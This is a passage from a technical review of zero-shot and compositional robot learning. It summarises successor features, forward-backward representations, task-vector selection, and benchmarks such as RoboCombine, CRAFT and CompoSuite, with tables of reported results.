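The table applies this to five equally common situations and two new rewards. The agent receives the first reward for lifting the block and the second when the block rests on a spot of the same colour.

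| Situation | Drawer opening | Block height | Lifting reward | Colour-match reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer closed, block on matching spot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drawer closed, block on other spot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawer open, block on matching spot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drawer open, block on other spot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawer closed, block raised | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For lifting, regression gives the weights (0, 1) and no error. For colour matching, the best weights are (0.5, 0), with a mean squared error of 0.3. The first two situations have identical features but different rewards, so no weighting can assign them different rewards. Worse, the fitted weights reward the arm for opening the drawer, which is irrelevant to the task. Adding a constant feature would remove that mistake and cut the error to 0.2, but the agent still couldn't distinguish the two spots.

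### From values to behaviour

Barreto and colleagues use generalised policy improvement to build a new policy from evaluations of old ones. In each state, the method estimates the value, under the new reward, of taking each action and then following each stored policy, and it picks the action with the highest value. They prove that, if the value estimates are exact, the new policy is at least as good as the best stored policy from every state.

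The agent can also do better than any of the policies it has already learned. Suppose the new task is to close the drawer, which corresponds to weights of (−1, 0), and the arm has only the opening and lifting policies. If the gripper is on the handle and the agent pushes the drawer in slightly before following the lifting policy, the drawer stays slightly more closed. The agent therefore pushes, then repeats the calculation at each step until the drawer is shut. But if the gripper starts on the other side of the table, no single action moves the drawer. Every action then looks equally good under the lifting policy, so the calculation doesn't favour moving towards the handle.

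Di Ventura and colleagues extend Barreto and colleagues' transfer bound to rewards that the features fit only approximately. With the estimation error written as in the policy-improvement theorem, the loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left[\|\phi\|_\infty\min_i\|w_r-w_i\|+\|r-\phi^\top w_r\|_\infty+\epsilon\right]$$

The first term measures how far the new weights are from the nearest weights $w_i$ for which the agent has an optimal policy. The second term is the largest error in fitting the reward, and ε is the largest error in the estimated values of the stored policies. In the closing task, the first term alone allows a loss of 400, although no policy can lose more than 100. In the colour-match task, the reward error alone allows a loss of 200. The bound is therefore useful only when the new task resembles an old one and the features can express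 its reward.

Later methods train one network for many weight vectors instead of searching a library. This removes the first term but makes the learning problem harder. Someone must still choose the features or learn them with another training objective, a difficulty that Di Ventura and colleagues call "the curse of φ".

### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, learn the features and the policies together. They begin with the successor measure $M^\pi$, which records how much discounted time the agent will spend in every state-action pair if it follows π. Multiplying these times by the rewards and adding them up gives the value of π for any reward whatsoever. A complete table would be far too large, so they approximate it with two networks:

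$$M^{\pi_z}(x,y)\approx \rho(y)\,F(x,z)^\top B(y)$$

Here $x$ is the current state-action pair, $y$ is a possible later one, and $\rho$ is the distribution of the training data. The forward network $F$ summarises where the agent is heading, and the backward network $B$ summarises how it can arrive somewhere. Both produce vectors of $d$ numbers. The vector $z$, also of length $d$, identifies one policy in the family. A new reward becomes such a vector by averaging over the data:

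$$z_r=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\left[r(s,a)\,B(s,a)\right]$$

The agent then takes the action that maximises $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$. If the factorisation is exact, this expression is the value function of the agent's own policy. The policy therefore picks the best action according to its own value function, which makes it optimal. Touati and Ollivier use this to prove that perfect training gives an optimal policy for every bounded reward.

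The vector can also combine objectives. To make the agent reach one state and avoid others, the user adds the target state's $B$ vector and subtracts a multiple of each forbidden state's $B$ vector. This can express a constraint such as "without touching the cup", which a picture of the final scene can't express.

The method can handle any reward only if $d$ is large enough. An exact factorisation of a finite environment can need as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. With 10,000 pairs and $d=100$, rewards can differ in 10,000 independent ways, but $z$ can capture only 100 of them. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. If $B$ gives the same vector for a block on the matching spot and a block on the other spot, and both are equally common in the data, then a reward of 1 for the match produces the same $z$ as a reward of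 0.5 for either spot, so both tasks get the same policy. In their experiments, the typical fault was that the agent headed for the right region but was imprecise about exactly where the reward was.

The accuracy requirement is also strict. If the average error in the predicted density $F^\top B$ is ε, the loss can reach $3\epsilon\|r\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$. At γ = 0.99 the density averages 100, and an average error of 0.33 allows a loss of about 100, the largest possible for rewards between 0 and 1. As with the simulation lemma, when these methods work in practice, their errors must do less harm than the worst case allows.

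Di Ventura and colleagues computed these errors exactly in a grid world with 104 states. With successor features, the reward error disappeared as the number of features grew, but a fixed library of policies then covered less of the task space. Forward-backward representations had no separate reward error. Adding dimensions improved their factorisation but made the networks harder to fit. The methods had similar total errors.

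*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) simplifies training by modelling only the policy that collected the data, then improving on that policy by one step for each new reward. Di Ventura and colleagues note that this works well in practice but no longer guarantees an optimal policy.

### Results on simulated bodies and robot arms

*TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest of these experiments, with 65 tasks. Its agent learns from recordings that contain no rewards. One encoder summarises the current state, a second produces the features that define tasks, and a predictor estimates the discounted sum of those features under each policy in the family. At test time, regression on states labelled with rewards produces a task vector, and the agent follows the matching policy without further training.

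On DMControl, where the maximum score is 1,000, results depended strongly on the input.

| Method | Body measurements | Camera images |
|---|---|---|
| TD-JEPA | 661 | 629 |
| Forward-backward | 648 | 456 |
| BYOL-γ, adapted for this test | 645 | 582 |

These tasks use different kinds of reward, such as rewards for walking and for standing, and none of the rewards appeared in training. The results are good evidence that one pretrained agent can pursue several objectives with the same body.

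Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated why image inputs cause problems for these methods in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. They compared versions of another successor-feature method, HILP, on keeping a two-legged walker upright. With images, HILP's reward estimates still tracked how well a recorded attempt had gone, but its value estimates tracked it much less closely. The agent could therefore recognise the task but misjudge which behaviour would accomplish it. Training the encoder separately, to predict the next internal state and infer which action had been taken, largely restored the value estimates. World models also learn by predicting the next state, so they and successor-feature methods may need similar encoders.

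The robot-arm results are much weaker. They come from OGBench, a suite of goal-reaching tasks with less varied recordings. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the best of the seven other methods chosen separately for each entry.

| Task | TD-JEPA, images | Best other, images | TD-JEPA, measurements | Best other, measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 67.8 | 76.4 | 34.2 | 79.4 |
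| Two cubes | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 20.0 |
| Scene with several objects | 14.2 | 11.2 | 38.4 | 45.4 |
| 3×3 puzzle | 2.4 | 2.6 | 15.6 | 18.8 |

On OGBench, most methods could often place one cube, but none placed two in more than a fifth of attempts. OGBench's narrower data may explain part of the contrast with DMControl, since the two suites differ in their recordings as well as their tasks. OGBench also uses only goal-reaching tasks, so it doesn't test whether an arm could follow a reward for moving slowly or avoiding a cup. There is therefore reasonable evidence that these methods can produce zero-shot behaviour for any reward when the task is moving a body around, but little evidence that they can when it involves handling objects.

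On selected DMControl tasks where zero-shot performance fell furthest short, fine-tuning the pretrained agents took far less data than training from scratch. This was often true even with the encoder frozen.

### Which rewards to practise

An agent that prepares for a family of rewards has to practise on some of them, and most methods draw task vectors at random from all directions. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, show why this works badly when the vectors are long. For a random task vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the variance in return between policies averages

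$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i$$

where the $\lambda_i$ measure how much the policies' accumulated features vary in each independent direction. If a body's possible behaviour varies in only five directions, with a variance of 1 in each, the average is 0.1 at 50 dimensions and 0.005 at 1,000. Most practice tasks then pay almost the same for every behaviour, and noise drowns out the difference between good and bad ones.

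Bendib and colleagues take their practice tasks from the recordings instead. They pick random stretches of behaviour, add up the discounted features along each, and rescale the sum to length 1. Each vector defines a task that rewards the behaviour in that stretch. They fit a distribution to many such vectors and sample practice tasks from it.

The new method raised average zero-shot performance by 20% on simulated cheetah, walker and four-legged bodies, and did better in 13 of 15 comparisons. With random practice tasks, performance on the cheetah and walker collapsed when the vectors had 750 or more dimensions, while the new method stayed fairly stable up to 1,000. This matters for the dimension problem because longer vectors can distinguish more rewards only if the agent can still learn from them.

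The improvement comes from preparing for fewer rewards. Mixing random tasks back in usually lowered the scores, but the test tasks were ordinary movements such as running and jumping, which the recordings probably resembled. The agent gets little practice at behaviours that are possible but rare in the recordings. Bendib and colleagues also point out that no sampling method can recover a reward that the features can't express. They did not test manipulation.

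### Collecting data that covers the tasks

Recordings are harder to obtain for a new robot. *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues, 2026) describes a forward-backward agent for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, trained on data that the agent collected itself in simulation. When the agent explored with random task vectors, its data narrowed to a small range of movements, and the policies made the robot drag its feet.

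FB-MEBE estimates how common each visited state is and picks rare ones as goals. Reaching them makes the data more even and exposes further rare states. The method chooses 80% of its exploration vectors this way and the rest at random. A separate value function discourages unnatural movement such as foot dragging.

Hu and colleagues tested the methods on 17 tasks of moving at a target velocity and 17 of holding the body at a target angle. FB-MEBE had the best average on the velocity tasks and roughly matched the best alternative on the angle tasks. All the methods did reasonably well at moderate speeds, but all except FB-MEBE did much worse at high speeds, and the plain forward-backward agent's data contained few fast movements. We would expect this if coverage limits transfer. However, pursuing rare states made FB-MEBE worse than some alternatives at holding small angles, which are close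 to the robot's normal posture.

The policies then ran on a physical Go2 without fine-tuning. An operator set the objective with a joystick, and the robot followed combined commands such as walking forward with its body pitched at 15°. Hu and colleagues describe the movements as stable, with no noticeable foot slipping, but they compared the methods quantitatively in simulation.

Hu and colleagues also guided the agent's exploration. For the velocity tasks, they directed it towards variety in horizontal velocity, and for the angle tasks, towards variety in the direction of gravity relative to its body. Training used no task rewards, but the researchers had already chosen the quantities those rewards would depend on. They expect the policies to struggle with tasks that require behaviour far outside the collected data.

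### Finding the right task vector

A well-trained family of policies is useful only if the agent picks the right one for the task. Bendib and colleagues supplied the rewards of 5,120 random states for each test task to guide that choice, but a person judging a physical robot can't label thousands of states before it moves.

In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026), the agent discovers the reward by acting. After each step, it updates its estimate of the reward weights by regression. It then chooses a task vector whose policy is expected either to earn high reward under that estimate or to visit features whose weights are still uncertain. Uncertainty counts for less in this choice as the trial goes on.

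In a 9×9 grid with nine features, the agent could act optimally after about 100–150 observations, averaged over ten random tasks. The method addresses the unknown-reward problem directly, but labelling all 81 states in the grid would have taken fewer observations. The experimenters built each reward from the agent's features, plus noise. The experiments therefore didn't test the method on a reward like colour matching, and Bagot and colleagues say that it can't proceed if the features don't encode the reward.

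Even with plenty of labels, the standard formula can select a poor policy from a family that contains a better one. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to approximation errors from pretraining, which can produce a task vector for behaviour that the data barely covers and whose value the agent overestimates. Its method starts from the formula's answer and searches nearby vectors for a higher estimated return. The estimate reweights recorded steps by how often the candidate policy would visit them, so it relies only on situations in the data. The paper reports consistent improvements over existing methods in simulated movement and goal-reaching tasks, without retraining the networks. The search takes extra computation for each task, which makes the method somewhat closer to planning.

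### Compared with planning in a world model

None of these experiments compares a behavioural foundation model with a world model and planner trained on the same data. The seven alternatives that Bagatella and colleagues tested all used successor features or a closely related method, and Hu and colleagues used an agent trained on each task's reward as their reference. Plan2Explore's DMControl average can't be compared with TD-JEPA's either, because the tasks and training data differed too much.

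The main advantage of precomputing is speed at test time. Newt's planner makes thousands of model predictions before each action, whereas a behavioural foundation model runs its policy network once. A planner, however, can use any reward function that can be computed from its predicted states, including one that isn't a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. A fair test would give both agents the same recordings and reward labels, and include rewards outside the span of the learned features. Manipulation would be the most informative setting because precomputed policies now do worst there.

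The approaches could also work together. When the reward changes, a behavioural foundation model can immediately give a short-horizon planner a new value function, while the planner handles the fine detail that the task vector blurs. Asadulaev and colleagues describe an existing method, LoLA, that scores short stretches of behaviour by adding such a value to the rewards collected along the way, although it collects those rewards in the environment instead of in a learned model.

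## Benchmark tests of new skill combinations

Some new tasks require no new skills, only a new combination of familiar ones. Researchers use "new combination" for two different tests:

- Known skills in a new order: open the drawer, then lift the block and put it inside.
- A known action with a new object or target: the arm has put the red block on the red plate and the blue block on the blue plate, and must now put the red block on the blue plate.

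Most systems tested on these benchmarks are vision-language-action models (VLAs) or world-action models (WAMs), which learn by imitating demonstrations. They follow an instruction instead of maximising a reward, so their scores don't measure how well an agent would do if it planned with a world model and learned by reinforcement.

Some of the causes of failure should also affect model-based agents, though. A world model is as likely as a policy learned by imitation to be unreliable in states missing from its training data, and a policy prior trained on only certain combinations will tend to propose them again. But a planner might search for a way out of an awkward position, and reinforcement learning gives an agent experience of its own mistakes.

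### RoboCombine: known skills in a new order

*Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simulated benchmark called RoboCombine. Its training data covers the 50 separate tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, such as placing a cup on a coaster or turning a switch. The test has 19 two-step tasks that combine these skills in pairs absent from training. In 15 of them, the robot places or arranges one object and then another. In the other four, it places an object and then turns a switch. Each policy makes 20 attempts per task, or 380 in total, and must complete both steps in the right order.

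Zhang and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, which is to demonstrate whole sequences. They took a VLA that had learned the separate skills and trained it further on a mixture of single skills and a limited set of complete sequences.

| Sequences in the test | Success in the right order |
|---|---|
| Included in training | 40.0% |
| Partly overlapping with training | 15.0% |
| No overlap with training | 4.4% |

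The policy seems to have learned particular sequences rather than how to chain skills in general. The three groups contain different tasks, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the decline. But *RoboHiMan* (2025) found a similar pattern in two well-known VLAs, π0 and π0.5, which did moderately well on sequences from training and failed almost completely on new ones.

The alternative is to give the robot one familiar instruction at a time. This can fail because the skills are in the wrong order, the switch comes at the wrong moment, or the robot cannot carry out the second skill. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes by testing policies in matched modes.

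| Mode | Order of skills | Moment of switching | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | From a language model | From a progress predictor | Original |
| Ordered | Correct order supplied | From a progress predictor | Original |
| Oracle | Correct order supplied | Correct moment supplied | Original |
| Enhanced | Correct order supplied | Correct moment supplied | Improved |

Each mode changes one thing from the mode above it, so the difference between the two scores measures the effect of that change. The progress predictor is a small network that uses a camera image to estimate how close the current skill is to completion. The policies produce actions in short batches, and the instruction changes only between batches.

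The next table compares four policies' results on RoboCombine with their published averages on the 50 separate tasks. Motus and FastWAM are WAMs, and the other two are VLAs.

| Policy | Separate tasks | Whole instruction at once | Ordered mode | Oracle mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motus | 88.7% | 10.0% | 17.4% | 19.7% |
| FastWAM | 91.9% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| LingBot-VLA | 86.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
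| π0.5 | 82.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Even when given the correct order and switching time, the best policy failed about four times out of five. Supplying the switching time raised Motus's score by only 2.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.44). Most of the remaining failures must therefore come from errors in carrying out the skills. FastWAM had the highest average on separate tasks but succeeded less than a third as often as Motus on sequences, so being good at separate tasks wasn't enough. Motus's lead is only weak evidence that predicting the future helps, because FastWAM is also a WAM and the policies differ in many other ways.

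### Why separate success rates don't multiply

If two skills each succeed 90% of the time and don't affect each other, the pair should succeed 81% of the time. For 18 of the 19 RoboCombine tasks, Motus has published success rates that clearly correspond to both steps. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted average success rate of about 77%, but Motus succeeded in only 20% of attempts at those tasks, even in the oracle mode.

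| First skill | Second skill | Rates multiplied | Motus, oracle mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse on pad | Phone on stand | 66% × 87% = 57% | 50% |
| Cup on coaster | Bread in basket | 99% × 91% = 90% | 75% |
| Cup on coaster | Fan on pad | 99% × 91% = 90% | 10% |
| Container on plate | Fan on pad | 98% × 91% = 89% | 0% |

The correct formula is

$$P(\text{both})=P(\text{first})\times P(\text{second}\mid\text{state left by the first})$$

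Testing the second skill separately measures only its success rate from the usual starting state. Demonstrations of putting a fan on a pad begin with the arms in their standard pose. After the cup task, the arms are in a different pose and the cup has moved, so the policy has to start from a handoff state that its training data may not cover. Zhang and colleagues call this mismatch the start-state gap.

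The size of the gap depends on the pair of skills. Placing bread and placing the fan each succeed 91% of the time on their own, but when they followed the cup task, the combined success rates were 75% and 10%. Rates from 20 attempts are imprecise, and Motus succeeded 30% of the time on the cup-and-fan task in the ordered mode, where it had to rely on the progress predictor. Still, the difference between 15 successes and 2 is too large to be due to chance.

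Handoffs between skills don't explain all the failures. In a separate oracle-mode test of a π0.5 policy, the reported rates imply that it completed the first step in only 133 of 380 attempts, or 35%. Published rates for π0.5 on the same first skills average about 80%. The start-state gap can't be responsible, because no earlier skill had disturbed the scene. A likely reason is that the combined scenes contain objects for both steps and look less familiar. Even with a perfect second step, this policy's overall success rate would have been only 35%.

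### Training each skill from more starting states

Zhang and colleagues tried to close the gap without demonstrating any sequences. Their method, Pose Robust Task Initialization (PRTI), works as follows:

1. Collect states from late in successful single-skill demonstrations, including the positions of the arms and objects and any contact between them.
2. For each skill, keep the states from which the robot could still carry it out.
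3. Generate new demonstrations of that skill starting from those states.
4. Train the policy on equal amounts of the new demonstrations and the usual ones.

They applied PRTI to the π0.5 policy, not to Motus, and compared it with two controls. In one, they trained the policy from randomly disturbed starting states. In the other, they returned the robot to its standard pose between the two skills but left the objects where they were. The first-step rates below are calculated from the other two columns.

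| Version of π0.5 | First step | Second step, if the first succeeded | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0% | 7.5% | 2.63% |
| Random starting states | 33.7% | 12.5% | 4.21% |
| Robot reset between steps | 31.8% | 29.8% | 9.47% |
| PRTI | 45.5% | 39.9% | 18.16% |

Resetting the robot's pose roughly quadrupled success on the second step, which suggests that an unfamiliar arm position is a large part of the problem. PRTI used no reset and did even better. Random variation helped much less, perhaps because it rarely produces the arrangements that a completed skill leaves behind.

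PRTI also improved the first step, so not all of its benefit comes from better handoffs. If only the second step had improved, overall success would have been about 14%. The repaired π0.5 reached roughly the same level as Motus without repair, and the experiments do not show whether repair would improve Motus as much.

An agent that learns a world model could do the equivalent by starting some of its exploration in states where other skills end. Its dynamics model, value function and policy prior would then have data from likely handoff states.

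Zhang and colleagues also trained π0.5 on 16 skills with a physical two-armed robot and tested 13 sequences of two to five steps, with five attempts each, scoring progress from 0 to 1. On sequences with no overlap with training, a policy trained on whole sequences scored 0.05, while one that received the correct instructions one at a time, with predicted switching, scored 0.77. The second policy scored only 0.52 on the sequences the first had trained on, so the non-overlapping sequences weren't simply harder. The scoring gives a lot of partial credit, including 0.7 for switching to the second step of a two-step task. PRTI raised average progress from 0.75 to 0.80 in the oracle mode, a small difference for so few attempts.

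### CRAFT: known actions with new targets

In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) tested four released VLAs that had trained on LIBERO-Goal, whose tasks all share one scene. They recombined the objects and targets of six pick-and-place training tasks into five new tasks, such as putting the wine bottle on the stove. The models averaged 89–97% on the original six tasks but only 2–51% on the new five. Their failures included picking up the right object and carrying it to the wrong place, which an awkward starting position can't explain.

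Many of the failures were successful performances of an old task.

| Result on the five new tasks | π0 | π0.5 | π0-FAST | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the new task | 2.9% | 50.9% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Completed an old task with the same object | 9.6% | 38.4% | 41.9% | 39.3% |
| Completed an old task with the same target | 48.8% | 2.8% | 4.1% | 25.5% |
| Completed another old task | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
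| Completed none of these | 38.1% | 7.9% | 33.7% | 31.3% |

In one example, π0.5 picked up the wine bottle as instructed but put it on the rack, as it had in training. In another test, it turned on the stove when given an empty instruction. Yang and colleagues suspect that the models partly infer their task from the scene instead of the instruction, which they call a vision shortcut.

Their main benchmark has four cubes and four plates in matching colours, which gives 16 combinations. The training data contains 50 demonstrations of each same-colour combination and none of the other 12. The cube's colour is always enough to identify the correct plate in these demonstrations, so a policy can fit them perfectly without using the word for the plate, just as a world model can fit successful demonstrations without using the action.

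To discourage the shortcut, CRAFT changes how the policy trains:

1. The policy computes a skill vector from the image and instruction, and a state vector from the image alone. It uses both to choose its actions.
2. Training swaps skill vectors between demonstrations. A vector from another demonstration of the same skill should still predict the right actions, while one from a different skill should predict them less well.
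3. Training then keeps an image from one demonstration but changes its instruction to a combination without demonstrations. If the robot is holding the red cube, for example, the new instruction might send it to the blue plate.
4. The training data doesn't show that movement, but it does show the robot placing something on the blue plate. Training combines the skill vector from the changed instruction with the state vector from that other demonstration, and teaches the policy to reproduce the other demonstration's actions.

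The loss for the fourth step is

$$\lVert v(x_r,t;\,z_r^{\text{state}},\tilde z_i^{\text{skill}})-u_r\rVert^2$$

Here $\tilde z_i^{\text{skill}}$ comes from image $i$ with its changed instruction, and everything with the subscript $r$ comes from the demonstration that supplies the actions. The policies gradually turn noise into actions. The input $x_r$ is a noisy version of the demonstrated actions, $t$ is the stage of this process, and $u_r$ is the direction the network $v$ should predict.

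The table compares CRAFT with ordinary fine-tuning. The three-step benchmark adds a button to press and has eight combinations, two of them demonstrated.

| Benchmark and policy | Ordinary, demonstrated | Ordinary, new | CRAFT, demonstrated | CRAFT, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, π0.5 | 100% | 8.4% | 99.0% | 84.2% |
| Two steps, π0 | 100% | 2.8% | 94.0% | 64.3% |
| Two steps, GR00T N1.7 | 98.8% | 1.1% | 99.0% | 72.1% |
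| Three steps, π0.5 | 100% | 0.7% | 99.7% | 62.6% |
| Three steps, π0 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 95.3% | 40.7% |
| Three steps, GR00T N1.7 | 97.7% | 1.1% | 99.3% | 31.9% |

CRAFT needs two kinds of changed instruction. The first kind changes the skill the robot needs now. The second changes only a later skill, so the robot should carry on as before. With π0.5 on the two-step benchmark, using only the first kind gave 14.7% success on new combinations, and using only the second gave 0.4%.

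The changed instructions use only the benchmark's colours and leave out the demonstrated combinations, so on the two-step benchmark they can only come from the 12 test combinations. CRAFT therefore trains on the test instructions, but without demonstrations of those tasks. This is good evidence that a policy can learn a combination without a demonstration, but not that it could handle a combination nobody had listed in advance. The method also assumes a fixed order of operations, so it doesn't address new sequences like those in RoboCombine.

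Splitting the task into separate instructions was much less effective. When Yang and colleagues trained π0.5 on individual skills and gave it one instruction at a time, it succeeded on 25.7% of new two-step combinations and 5.8% of new three-step ones. Switching between skills may have contributed to the failures, because the robot had only practised placing a green cube on the green plate.

Yang and colleagues also tested the same kind of task on a physical arm, using 20 demonstrations of each same-colour combination. After ordinary fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 60 attempts at new combinations, compared with 43 of 60 for CRAFT. Each version succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts at the demonstrated combinations.

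### Modular skills

Engineers can also build each skill so that it works from whatever state it starts in. In *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with a library of hand-built skills for a physical robot arm. A language model breaks down the instruction once, and a program assembles the skills in order. Each skill then locates the relevant objects, plans its own movement and uses feedback to correct it.

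In the sorting task, the robot handled 93% of objects correctly and got all ten right in 16 of 30 trials, or 53%. This is close to 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 48%, so the success rates roughly multiply here. That makes sense because each skill measures the current positions instead of relying on a familiar starting state. But sorting repeats the same few skills, so it is an easier test than joining skills that have never been combined.

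The library later grew to cover pouring water, inserting a plug and flipping a package, with success rates of 77–83%. Each task reused some existing skills but required one new hand-built skill. The approach avoids retraining, but an engineer has to build any skills the library lacks.

Learned skills can also be modular. In *GT-VLA*, Zhong, Peng and Vishwanath (2026) gave each type of skill its own action network and used a general vision-language model to mark where the robot should go. On three simulated LIBERO suites kept out of training, their system succeeded 43.8% of the time, against 15.8% for π0.5. AtomicVLA, which has separate networks for each skill but no outside guidance, reached 33.9%. The held-out suites also changed objects and layouts, so the results don't measure skill recombination alone.

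Much stronger results come from relying on pretraining to understand the task and using simulation to teach the model how to move the arm. In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen 3.6 27B, a general vision-language model that usually identified the right objects and goals but issued correct movement commands only 36% of the time. They trained it on 40 simple simulated tasks, first on its own successful attempts and then by reinforcement learning. Its success rate on RoboLab-120, a simulated set with none of the training tasks, rose from 8.3% to 74.0%, about the same as GPT-6 Astra's 72.2%. On a physical robot, both models succeeded 96.7% of the time.

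The trained model receives measured object positions and sends target poses to a motion controller, but it does not use a learned world model to predict the results. Its success shows that reinforcement learning on simple tasks can produce movements that work in new combinations, at least when a general model interprets the task. Another modular system, *RoboCoach* (2026), averaged 35% on four new physical sequences, while a single VLA scored zero.

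### CompoSuite: generating experience for new combinations

CompoSuite is a simulated reinforcement-learning benchmark that combines four robot arms, four objects, four obstacles and four objectives into 256 tasks. Changing the objective from pushing to placing on a shelf changes the reward function, while changing the arm or object changes the dynamics.

*Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a standard split with 224 training tasks and 32 test tasks. In a harder split, the agent trains on 56 tasks and is then tested on 63 tasks that use the IIWA robot arm. Only 64 tasks use that arm, so at most one of them can be among the training tasks.

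In *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on expert data from 14 of the 64 IIWA tasks. It produces transitions, each with a state, action, reward and next state, so it captures some of the same information as a world model. It has a separate encoder and decoder for each object, obstacle and objective. For example, after training on pushing a box and putting a plate on a shelf, it can combine the relevant parts to generate data for pushing the plate.

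The procedure runs in rounds:

1. Generate artificial data for tasks without real data.
2. Train a separate policy for each task on its artificial data.
3. Test each policy in the real simulator.
4. If a policy succeeds often enough, add its artificial data to the generator's training set and repeat.

After four rounds, the policies averaged 55% success on 32 held-out tasks, 22 percentage points higher than with the first generator. A generator that treated each transition as an undivided block produced worse policies despite going through the same rounds.

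This is the clearest evidence from CompoSuite that reusable parts can help with new rewards, because the generator has to predict both the movement and the reward for an unfamiliar combination. However, each round tests policies on the held-out tasks and uses the results to select training data, and the reported 55% uses the best policy found for each task, so it isn't a strict zero-shot score. The method never uses its generator to search over actions, so the results don't show whether a planner could use such a generator.

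### Planning over whole skills

Shi, Lim and Lee (2022), in *Skill-based Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, brought skill combination closer to planning. Their agent, SkiMo, learns a set of ten-step skills from recordings without rewards, together with a model that jumps straight to the end of each skill:

$$\hat h_{t+10}=D(h_t,z)$$

Here $h_t$ is the current internal state and $z$ identifies the skill. A plan covering 200 movements needs 20 predictions instead of 200, so errors have fewer chances to compound. The planner searches over sequences of skills as TD-MPC searches over sequences of actions. For each new task, SkiMo learns a new reward predictor, value function and high-level policy.

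One test of SkiMo uses a simulated kitchen in which the arm must open the microwave, turn on the light, slide one cabinet open and then open a hinged cabinet. The recordings rarely show the arm moving from one of these steps to the next. Shi and colleagues report that SkiMo learned long tasks with fewer interactions than earlier model-based and skill-based methods. It practiced further on each task and updated its skill model during that practice. *Dynamic Contrastive Skill Learning with State-Transition Based Skill Clustering* (2025) keeps this kind of model but lets skills vary in length.

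A model that predicts where a whole skill ends can still be wrong when the skill starts from a state unlike those in the training recordings. If the recordings only show the arm lifting the block from its standard pose, the model could mispredict the result of lifting the block beside an open drawer, and the planner would get no signal that the prediction was wrong.

### World models that learn one skill after another

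Zhou, Watson and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test with world-model agents in *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks*. They built six short sequences of tasks using Meta-World's simulated objects. Each sequence ends with a task that combines the earlier ones. In one, an agent learns to pick up and place a cube, then to open a drawer, and then to open the drawer and put the cube inside.

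The world model carries over from task to task, but the reward predictor, value function and policy start from scratch on each one, so outdated values and priors can't explain poor transfer. The agent practises the final task with frequent rewards, so the experiment measures how quickly it learns a combination of skills, not whether it succeeds at the first attempt.

A transfer score of zero means the agent learned the final task no faster than an agent starting from scratch, and a negative score means it learned more slowly. The forgetting score measures how much performance on the earlier tasks declined. Each figure is an average over two courses and four training methods.

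| What the final task combines | DreamerV3 transfer | TD-MPC2 transfer | DreamerV3 forgetting | TD-MPC2 forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known movements in the same scene | 21.6 | 16.8 | 5.9 | 32.2 |
| Known objects, with similar movements | 24.5 | −1.9 | 11.8 | 57.8 |
| Both movements and objects | 15.5 | 1.5 | 30.1 | 68.7 |

DreamerV3 reused what it had learned in all three cases, while TD-MPC2 gained almost nothing once the objects changed. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to DreamerV3's reconstruction loss. Their explanation fits the theory of dropped information, although the two agents also differ in their internal states and how they choose actions.

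Transfer also depended on the training method. Mixing 5% of the earlier tasks' data into later training gave the best transfer and cut forgetting to about half the level of ordinary fine-tuning. Agents penalised for changing important weights learned the final task more slowly than agents trained from scratch, because the penalty also prevented useful adjustments.

Zhou and colleagues then tested a modular agent based on the Prismatic World Model, which is unrelated to Georgiev and colleagues' PWM. For each new task, the agent adds three small dynamics networks, freezes the old ones, and learns how much weight to give each network. To isolate the effect of this design, Zhou and colleagues gave the agent and TD-MPC2 the same frozen image encoder.

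| Agent with the shared encoder | Transfer | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Modular agent | 36.2 | 3.9 |
| TD-MPC2 with ordinary fine-tuning | 38.1 | 35.0 |

The modular design almost eliminated forgetting but didn't improve transfer. TD-MPC2's high transfer score suggests that a stable encoder matters more for reuse. But this encoder had an unfair advantage because it was trained on expert demonstrations of every task, including the final ones. Without it, the modular agent did no better than TD-MPC2.

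The modular agent could reuse its old dynamics networks in new combinations. In a series of tasks that involved moving a cube between differently coloured bins, it kept nearly all of its performance on the final task when it could use only the networks from earlier tasks, but it did poorly with only the new networks.

The agent chose networks less sensibly when the final task had several stages. It learns one set of weights for the whole task, so it can't rely on the drawer networks while opening the drawer and then switch to the cube networks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that weights that change with the current state and extra capacity for learning the transitions between skills would help.

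## Trials on physical robots

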